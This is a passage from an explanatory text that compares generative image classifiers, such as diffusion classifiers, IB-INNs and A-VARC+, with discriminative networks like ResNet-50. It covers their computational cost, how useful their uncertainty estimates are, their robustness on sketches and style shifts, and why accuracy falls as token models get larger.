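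The differences in computation are more certain. The diffusion classifier needs about 100,000 times as many operations as the ResNet because it runs the model many times for every class. The IB-INN runs once and compares distances to the class means. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) reports that a diffusion classifier takes 3.72 seconds per image on an A100 graphics processor. It also found that accuracy on chest X-rays and skin lesions rose when the most uncertain predictions were excluded. The uncertainty is therefore useful for ranking images by how likely their predictions are to be correct, but a model can rank well and still be badly calibrated.

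Evidence on robustness is mixed. On sketches of ImageNet objects, Chen and colleagues found that the diffusion classifier reached 53.7% accuracy, the ResNet-50 45.5%, A-VARC+ 34.0% and the IB-INN 14.6%. They infer that the diffusion classifier's advantage comes from learning to remove noise, not from modelling the input as such. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes pictures gradually, a diffusion classifier lost 10.6 points of accuracy on average under snow and cartoon styles, while two discriminative networks lost 7 and 5.

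The conflict between density and classification persists in newer models. Chen and colleagues tested their token model at four sizes without the refinements in A-VARC+. The larger versions generated better pictures, but accuracy fell from 83.3% for the smallest to 65.0% for the largest. A powerful model can predict the next part of a picture from the earlier parts even when given the wrong label, so the label affects the density less. Fine-tuning the models to give each picture a lower density under a wrong label raised accuracy to 88.7% for the smallest and 71.6% for the largest. The cross-entropy in an IB-INN works similarly, pushing pictures away from the wrong class means.
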